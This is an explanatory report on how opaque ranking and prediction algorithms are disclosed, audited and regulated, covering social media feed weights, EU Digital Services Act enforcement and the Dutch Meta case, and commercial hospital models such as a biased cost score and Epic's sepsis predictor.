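A large platform may hold hundreds of millions of posts or videos, too many to score for each user. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) describe the usual solution, in which one program picks a shortlist and a second scores the items on it.

To score a post, a model estimates the chance that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The company gives each action a weight, and the software multiplies each chance by its weight and adds up the results:

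score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(repost) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

Twitter, now called X, published its weights in 2023. The table applies four of them to two invented posts. "Negative feedback" means the user asks to see fewer posts like it, or blocks or mutes its author.

| Action | Weight | Report on a city budget: chance | Points | Insult aimed at a politician: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
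| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 5% | 0.675 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 0.4% | −0.296 |
| Score | | | 0.131 | | 0.409 |

The insult ranks first, although the user is less likely to like it and four times as likely to object to it. If the company cut the weight of a reply to 1, the budget report would score 0.006 and the insult −0.216, so the order would reverse.

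The weights do not explain the chances, which come from a neural network.

The choice of what to predict matters as much as the weights. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks and began to favour the time people spent watching. Gamba and colleagues give two explanations, which may both be true: ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles, and longer viewing allowed YouTube to show more advertisements. Researchers still disagree about whether people are glad afterwards to have watched the videos they spend the longest watching.

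### What companies changed and disclosed by choice

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that started conversations between friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected news to fall from about 5% of the feed to about 4%. Facebook did not publish the new weights, which became public in 2021 after a former employee, Frances Haugen, copied internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that a like was worth 1 point, a simple reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30.

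Facebook's staff warned that these weights rewarded outrage. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had started to attack opponents more because such posts now spread further. One party's team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. Keeping the weights secret therefore did not prevent gaming, because parties could adapt by watching which of their posts did well. It did keep researchers and readers from knowing how posts were ranked.

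Criticism of opacity does not explain the 2018 change well. Zuckerberg justified it with research on well-being, and the internal documents show that Facebook was also worried that people were commenting and posting less. The company was under political pressure over false news in the 2016 US election, but that pressure concerned what the feed spread, not whether anyone could inspect it.

Facebook responded more directly to the demand for explanations in March 2019, when it added a menu item called "Why am I seeing this post?". The item told users, for example, that they belonged to the group where the post appeared, often interacted with its author, or often watched videos. It also linked to settings for unfollowing people or seeing their posts first. It did not show the weights, the predicted chances or which posts the feed had left out.

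These were after-the-fact explanations, and users could not check them. A test of similar labels on TikTok gives reason to doubt them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

X went further in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, by publishing much of the code that selects and ranks posts. Soon afterward it published the weight that each action, such as a reply, carries in a post's score. According to the accompanying notes, engineers first set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, which is partly why rare actions such as replies had high weights. The engineers later adjusted the weights to improve the company's own measures of success. X left out the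 trained models, the data behind them, and the code for advertising and for detecting abuse. Outsiders could therefore study the design but could not run a real post through it to see its score.

In January 2026 X released the code of a new system built on the technology behind Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company xAI. The code lists the actions that the model predicts, including replies, reposts, blocks and time spent on a post, and adds up their weighted chances as before. This time X withheld the values of the weights, citing security, so readers could learn less from the code about how posts are ranked. Its engineers had also removed nearly all the hand-written rules about what makes a post relevant and relied on the neural network instead, which made the system harder to understand than the earlier one.

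Musk had called for the code to be public before he bought Twitter, so his views are a simpler explanation for the first release than the warnings of 2015 to 2018. He had no obligation to publish the weights again.

### Whether ranking changes people's views

The largest test of a feed without engagement ranking took place during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) describe the test, which they ran with Facebook's parent company, Meta. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the normal ranking.

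People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts. On Facebook they saw fewer posts with insults or slurs, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. The researchers found no significant effect on how polarised people were, how much they knew about politics or most of the other attitudes they measured.

Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had changed the normal feed during the study, introducing emergency measures around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy news sources fell by at least 24%. The comparison group therefore used a ranked feed with unusually little misinformation, so the study may have made ordinary ranking look better at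 limiting misinformation than it was. Guess and colleagues stood by their results, which do describe the feed in those months. The criticism weakens the finding on attitudes less, although a ranked feed with more misinformation might have produced a difference there too.

The dispute also shows how much outside researchers depend on Meta. Michael Wagner, a professor and the project's appointed observer, called the researchers' work with the company "independence by permission" because Meta's staff knew which data existed, while the academics had to find out what to ask for.

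Researchers later studied Twitter, now X, without the company's help. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 users in February 2023 with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Among the political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts to the chronological ones.

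For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's feeds themselves. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and moved more of them up for others. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared two points to the change in the US over about three years. No one knows whether the effect would last or grow over months of use.

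The strongest evidence that X's own ranking shifts opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) by Gauthier and colleagues. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those moved to the algorithmic one became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and about 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The algorithm showed them more conservative posts and fewer from news organisations. Their party loyalty and their feelings about the other party did not change.

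Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The likely reason, Gauthier and colleagues found, is that people had started to follow conservative activists while on the algorithmic feed and still followed them after the ranking was turned off. This helps reconcile the study with the one on Facebook and Instagram, which only removed the ranking for people who had long used it. It also suggests a limit to a legal right to switch off a personalised feed, because users still follow the accounts that the feed led them to.

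### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) became law in 2022. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use each month. The list includes Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, and Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026. Five duties bear on ranking:

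1. All but the smallest platforms must state in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use, and how users can change them.
2. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling.
3. Each year they must assess the risks their systems create, and then reduce them. The risks include harm to elections and public debate, to fundamental rights, to minors and to people's mental health.
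4. Each year they must pay an independent firm to audit their compliance, and respond if it finds failures.
5. They must give qualified researchers data for studying these risks.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover or accept binding promises instead. The DSA does not forbid ranking by predicted engagement.

The first duty closely resembles what Diakopoulos asked for in 2016, but this does not show that his proposals led to it. The Commission proposed the law in December 2020, after scandals over foreign interference in elections and the misuse of Facebook data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The law covers illegal goods and hate speech as well as ranking. Haugen's documents came out in autumn 2021, too late to have prompted the proposal but in time to influence the negotiations. The early critics probably contributed ideas for the law, but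 legislators wanted one because of the scandals.

The law's effect on the companies is easier to establish. In August 2023, just as the duties began to apply, Meta and TikTok announced that users in the EU could turn off personalised recommendations in parts of their apps where they previously could not. The timing and the restriction to Europe suggest that the companies made the change because of the law.

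### What the first auditors tested

Solarova and colleagues examined the first audit reports on four platforms, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. On the duty to let users choose how their feed works, the published reports describe these checks:

| Platform | What the auditor did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
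| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | How much the recommendations changed |
| Facebook and Instagram | Checked that users could find and change the option | What the feed showed afterwards |
| TikTok | Examined the options | Enough evidence about all the changes TikTok made to its recommender system during the year |

KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion because it said it lacked evidence. The other platforms got positive conclusions, although their auditors had published little more than KPMG had. This gives auditors an incentive not to admit uncertainty, since the platform pays them and admitting it leads to a worse result. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were almost identical, even though people use the two apps differently.

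Solarova and colleagues also looked at two rules on advertising rather than news. The DSA bans profiling-based advertisements to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta's auditors took this to mean the age users gave when they signed up, which a child can easily falsify. YouTube's auditors reported that the platform's system sorted adults from minors with reasonable accuracy, but they gave no figure. The other rule bans targeting people by sensitive data such as health or religion. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked forbidden keywords, which would not reveal whether the system reached the same people by analysing their behaviour.

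Solarova and colleagues could read only the non-confidential versions of the audit reports, so the auditors may have done more than those versions show. The researchers trace the weakness to methods designed for accounts and office software, which change slowly. A control that an accountant checks in March will probably still work in April, but a recommender system may have been retrained many times by then.

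They propose testing with simulated users instead. For example, an auditor could set up two accounts in the same town that follow the same pages. The auditor uses one to watch football for a week and the other to watch election clips, then switches both to the feed without profiling. If the option works, the two feeds should look much the same. If one is still full of election clips, the platform is probably still using the account's history, even if it claims otherwise in its documents. An auditor could repeat the test every month without seeing the ranking code.

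Auditors also need enough data to catch rare problems. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking samples of posts for each type of risk, and points out that EU rules require auditors to justify their sample sizes. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 500 posts has a 61% chance of containing no example. The auditor would need about 3,000 posts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Samples collected before moderation show what people upload, while those collected afterwards show what users are likely to see. To find harms that come from seeing many similar posts in a row, an auditor has to follow whole sessions instead.

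### The Dutch case on feed choice

A lawsuit soon tested EY's audit finding that the feed options on Facebook and Instagram were "directly and easily accessible", as the DSA requires. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, disagreed. Meta offered a chronological feed, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which monitors media law, the option was not prominent and the apps went back to the profiled feed once the user closed them. In April 2025 Bits of Freedom and others complained to the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued the company in Amsterdam.

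On 2 October 2025, four weeks before a Dutch general election, the court ruled for Bits of Freedom. It ordered Meta to make the option without profiling easy to reach in each part of the apps, and to keep the user's choice when they moved around an app or reopened it (DLA Piper, 2025). EY's audit period had ended more than a year earlier, and Meta may have changed the apps in between. But an auditor could have tested for resetting within a minute by choosing the chronological feed, closing the app and opening it again.

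Meta appealed, but changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026 (DSA Observatory, *Ineffective by design*, 2026). In February, Bits of Freedom (2026) reported that most Dutch users now had the choice. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal again ruled in the group's favour in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), and users in the Netherlands kept the choice. The court also doubled the maximum penalty for disobeying to €10 million (Digital Watch, *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*).

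The group then spent months using the apps to check whether Meta was following the court's orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026).

The Dutch lawsuit against Meta is the clearest case of a rule changing how people can use a news feed. Meta made the change for Dutch users three months after the ruling, so the lawsuit explains it better than a general change of policy would. Both judgments came from fast-track proceedings, so a full trial could still follow. Now that the setting lasts, it would be worth measuring how many Dutch users chose the chronological feed and whether they then read different news.

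### The Commission's cases against X, TikTok and Meta

The Commission itself has mostly pursued other problems. These are its main actions from December 2025 to early December 2026 that concern feeds, advertising or researchers' access:

| Company and date | Subject | Connection with news | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | Paid checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | Indirect, since researchers need data to study ranking | €120 million fine |
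| TikTok, February 2026 | Endless scrolling and other addictive design | None | Preliminary finding |
| Meta, July 2026 | Addictive design on Facebook and Instagram | None | Preliminary finding |
| TikTok, November 2026 | Repeated recommendations that may harm mental health | Indirect, since the same system ranks news | Preliminary finding |
| Meta, December 2026 | Scam advertisements | None | Preliminary finding |

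The decision on X was the first to find that a company had broken the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: X sold blue checkmarks that misled users about who was behind an account, its archive of advertisements was unreliable, and it prevented researchers from collecting public posts. The last breach matters most for news, because outsiders cannot measure what a feed promotes without data. A separate investigation into how X handles illegal content and information manipulation was still open after two years.

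X then promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop banning them from collecting it automatically. A board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit, but the Commission accepted it in July 2026 after clarifying several points, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an audit, so the result will not be known before 2027. The company is also trying to overturn the fine, with US government support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

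In November 2026 the Commission challenged TikTok's ranking system. Officials told Martin (2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*) that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before. The Commission's preliminary view is that when users show interest in videos about sadness, isolation or body image, TikTok's "For You" feed shows them more and more of these videos. Investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists and obtained internal documents, but one official said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

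In its own yearly assessment, TikTok rated the risk "medium-high" before its safeguards and "medium" after them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains why the lower rating is hard to justify. TikTok's main safeguard spreads out similar videos that are permitted but may be harmful in large numbers, and the company did not disclose how many in a row it allows. As evidence that the risk had fallen, it cited the removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but those removals don't show how often the feed repeats permitted videos.

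TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which showed that TikTok had withheld such safeguards from a control group of about 10% of its users. TikTok could compare that group with its other users to see whether the safeguards reduced repetition, but withholding them left some vulnerable users unprotected.

The Commission believes TikTok's safeguards do not work, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and tapping "not interested" loses its effect after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for, rather than on signals such as how long they watch. This goes well beyond disclosure, because it would change what the system predicts and rewards. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026), and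 can still contest the evidence before any final decision.

Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired a provision in the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The provision would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals to choose what children see. It would apply to news as well as other videos, but only in children's feeds.

The remaining cases have even less to do with news. The February finding against TikTok concerned features that may put users on "autopilot", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In its similar finding against Meta, the Commission stressed the danger to children and vulnerable adults, Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports. The scam advertisements drew billions of views in the EU, according to the European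 Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission opened an investigation into TikTok and election risks in December 2024, after a little-known candidate rose suddenly in Romania's presidential election, but none of its three preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026 dealt with election risks.

### The United States and the level of effect reached

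The United States has no federal law like the DSA. In 2019 senators from both parties introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which used the critics' language, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have required large platforms to tell users when an "opaque algorithm" was ranking their feed and to let them switch to a version that used only personal data they had knowingly provided.

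Such a law would now face constitutional objections. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects, as speech, a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own standards. It did not decide whether this protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Two months later, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they moderate hate speech and misinformation. A duty to publish neutral facts about ranking might be upheld, but a company would probably challenge it.

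US states have had more success with protections for minors. In 2024, California and New York passed laws that restrict personalised feeds for children unless a parent consents. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay states up to $16.68 billion to settle claims that Facebook and Instagram are addictive for young people (Visser, 2026, *Meta treft miljardenschikking in zaak over verslavende apps*). It also promised limits on use and stricter blocks at night. These measures reduce the time young people spend on feeds but don't change how news is ranked for adults.

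On news ranking, the United States has reached only "acknowledged". The EU has reached "rule made" and partly "rule obeyed". The risk assessments and audits exist, but some audits tested very little. The EU has also reached "use changed" in one respect, because people can now turn off profiling, and in the Netherlands the apps have to remember that choice. The default feeds still rank by predicted engagement, and the Dutch change is less than a year old, too recent to count as lasting.

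## From 2019: what hospitals learned about the opaque models they use

Hospitals can check a model against their own records, which show what later happened to each patient it scored, whereas researchers who want to test a news feed usually have to ask the company for data. In 2019 and 2021, researchers published tests of two commercial products that many US hospitals relied on, and found serious faults in both. Meanwhile, doctors and computer scientists were arguing about whether explanations or better testing would protect patients from faulty models.

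### A score that measured cost instead of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

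The software turned a year of insurance claims into a risk score. It used age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider the others in the top 45%.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

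The cause was that the software predicted patients' medical costs for the next year. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors all reduce the care that Black patients receive. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so an audit that checked only the accuracy of the cost forecasts would have missed the problem.

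To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at that point. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably achieve less, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no software knows in advance. The researchers also trained three models of their own, identical except for the outcome they predicted:

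| Outcome predicted | Black share of the 3% with the highest scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among people with similar scores.

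The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which they did not name. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams tested a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a future version, but the paper does not report a change in the product that hospitals were using.

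Secrecy usually prevents this kind of study, and Obermeyer and colleagues stress that researchers rarely see a commercial tool's inputs, outputs and target together. Yet people in the industry could have known that the target was cost, because in 2016 the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared ten such products, including this one, by how well they predicted it. Until Obermeyer and colleagues' study, there had been no comparison of the scores with patients' health separately for each race.

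An interpretable model would not have solved the problem by itself, because predicted cost is just as biased a measure of need when people can see how the model calculates it. An explanation of one patient's score would have listed diagnoses and past bills, which all look reasonable. A plain statement of what the software predicted, as Diakopoulos had recommended for algorithms in general, would have been more useful. The early warnings also had some influence on the study, which cites ProPublica's work on COMPAS and the Oakland study of drug arrests.

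### The sepsis model: 22 caught, 44 missed

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, offered them a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 at the University of Michigan.

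The model scored 0.63 for ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing, which was much worse than Epic had reported. The researchers counted a patient as flagged if the risk score reached 6, a cut-off within Epic's recommended range. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them. It flagged 6,971 stays in total. For every 1,000 stays, that works out as follows, with rounding:

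| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 159 |
| Not flagged | 44 | 774 |

About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis, and doctors had often already started treating those who did. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about five per 1,000 hospital stays. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one such patient. A hospital might accept that if each check took a minute, but staff who see so many false alarms may start to ignore them all.

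Epic disputed the findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. Epic also said that staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model.

The point about the cut-off is only partly convincing. A higher cut-off would have reduced the 159 false alarms but missed more than 44 cases, as Epic acknowledged. The score of 0.63 does not depend on the cut-off, because it summarises the model's performance across all cut-offs. Epic's argument about definitions was better. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the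 researchers said that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis, but that billing codes are too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would work well at another.

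The sepsis model was opaque because it was proprietary, not because it was complex. It was a form of logistic regression, the simple method that the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s had preferred because they could interpret it. One of its inputs was whether doctors had ordered antibiotics, which they often do when they already suspect an infection. After a further study in 2024, researchers suspected that the model's predictions partly reflected what doctors already believed (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

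A doctor who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs could have raised this concern before anyone ran a test. Epic told Jercich that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. If so, hundreds of hospitals could have seen the problem but used the model anyway.

### Epic's replacement

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company adopted a widely accepted clinical definition of sepsis and, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. Both changes addressed the critics' complaints.

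However, the published study probably did not prompt the overhaul. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that development began in February 2021, four months before the study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). The first model's poor results in daily use are a more likely reason. It sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. The study may still have influenced the final design, and it made the problem hard for other hospitals to overlook.

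Epic also said that the new definition did not exist when it developed the first model. But an international group published that definition in 2016, two years before Epic released the model, so Epic had time to test the model against the definition before hundreds of hospitals came to rely on the model.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The researchers set the cut-off at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases. Their figures imply these approximate results per 1,000 visits at the sites with the lowest and highest scores:

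| | University of Michigan | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 41 | 18 |
| Caught | 25 | 11 |
| Missed | 16 | 7 |
| False alarms | 160 | 40 |

At Michigan, the number of false alarms was about the same as in the 2021 study, although the two studies defined sepsis differently and the new one included emergency patients who were never admitted. Epic advised against using the new model's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases developed in that period. The new study excluded these cases, so the model would have caught a smaller share of all cases than the table shows.

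The new model combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the one it replaced. Epic improved accuracy by moving further from the interpretable models Rudin had asked for. Her rule would have allowed this if no interpretable model could do as well, but the study did not test whether one could. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

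### Whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model

Regulators had suggested explanations as a safeguard, on the theory that a doctor who sees why a model reached its answer will notice when the reason is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this theory with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

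The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They first did this without AI and then saw predictions from a normal model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. A random half of the participants also saw image explanations that highlighted the areas the model had relied on.

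| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Normal model | 75.9% |
| Normal model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased model made participants much less accurate, and the explanations did not clearly help. They raised accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left participants less accurate than they were without AI.

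Some explanations showed that the model was relying on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A doctor could spot this error by recognising that the highlighted bone was a sign of age, but then had to decide to distrust the prediction. In ordinary practice, doctors would have less reason to expect a trick than they did in the study.

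Explanations may not add much to good models either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlighted images raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain could be due to chance.

### The argument over requiring explanations

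In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had already argued against making explanations a condition for using medical AI. They accepted that explanations can help developers study a model's general behaviour, but thought current methods could not reliably justify a decision about an individual patient. A highlighted area on an X-ray shows which part of the image influenced the model's output, but not which feature in that part did. A doctor who sees a shadow in a highlighted lung may assume that the model used the shadow too, when it used something else in that area.

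Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommended testing models thoroughly, both on data from the source used to build them and on data from elsewhere. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also from 2021, gave a similar warning about after-the-fact explanations. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) describes the related response of giving up on such explanations and using models that are readable from the start. The failures of highlighted images therefore count against one remedy for opacity, but they do not show that doctors can do without understanding a model.

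Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) replied to the critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They agreed that explanations of images are hard to interpret, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. But they argued that when a model uses health records and its explanation points to a patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible reasons for the prediction. This is a fair limit on the criticism, though it still needs testing. An experiment like Jabbour's could give doctors a biased model that uses health records and check whether they notice when it relies on an irrelevant laboratory result.

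Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison with drugs that work for unknown reasons. They argue that AI is more like an X-ray machine, which only trained staff may operate because they need to know how it can go wrong. They also point out that trials are slow and expensive, and often recruit patients who differ from those in ordinary practice. Developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before spending money on a trial. The asthma error in the pneumonia model supports their point.

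Explanations may also matter to patients even when a model is accurate. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends a cancer treatment because it prolongs life, without considering that the patient may care more about quality of life. A trial could show that the treatment works as predicted, but without an explanation the patient still could not question the value judgement behind the recommendation.

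### Proving an opaque model by trial

In 2019 the cardiologist Eric Topol told Undark that hospitals should use opaque models that had been validated in trials on current patients, even if doctors did not know why they worked. Breast cancer screening has since become the best example of this approach.

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The software rated each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms rated 10, and one radiologist read the rest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in the Lancet Digital Health that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and required 44% fewer readings.

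Finding more cancers is not necessarily better, because some of them would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled one. Gommers and colleagues published these results in the Lancet in January 2026:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
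| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Radiologists could safely do far fewer readings without understanding how the network rated the images. This strongly supports the philosopher Alex John London's argument that testing matters more than explanation.

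The result applies to one program used in one way in one country. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that the software could work alone. Even a large trial could miss a serious error like the one about asthma, because harm to a small group may barely change the average. To detect such harm, researchers would have to plan before the trial to examine the groups most likely to be at risk.

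Trials can also show that a weak model is useful. Epic's first sepsis model had poor accuracy at Michigan, but it sped up treatment at MetroHealth, which had organised its staff to respond. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned emergency patients there to usual care or to care in which the model alerted doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others.

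The evidence for another Epic product is weaker. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, connected Epic's model for detecting worsening patients directly to its emergency response teams. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that deaths fell by 18%. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes this as an association, so other changes at the hospitals might explain part of the fall. The alerts also led to more visits by the response teams, and the extra visits may have helped whether or not the model chose the right patients.

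Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published by the company in Science in October 2026, that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both worked through the cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft reports that on very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The study shows that the system can diagnose better than these physicians when both have the same information available, but not what happens to patients when a hospital uses it. That depends on whether doctors follow its good advice, reject its bad advice and have enough time to consider it.

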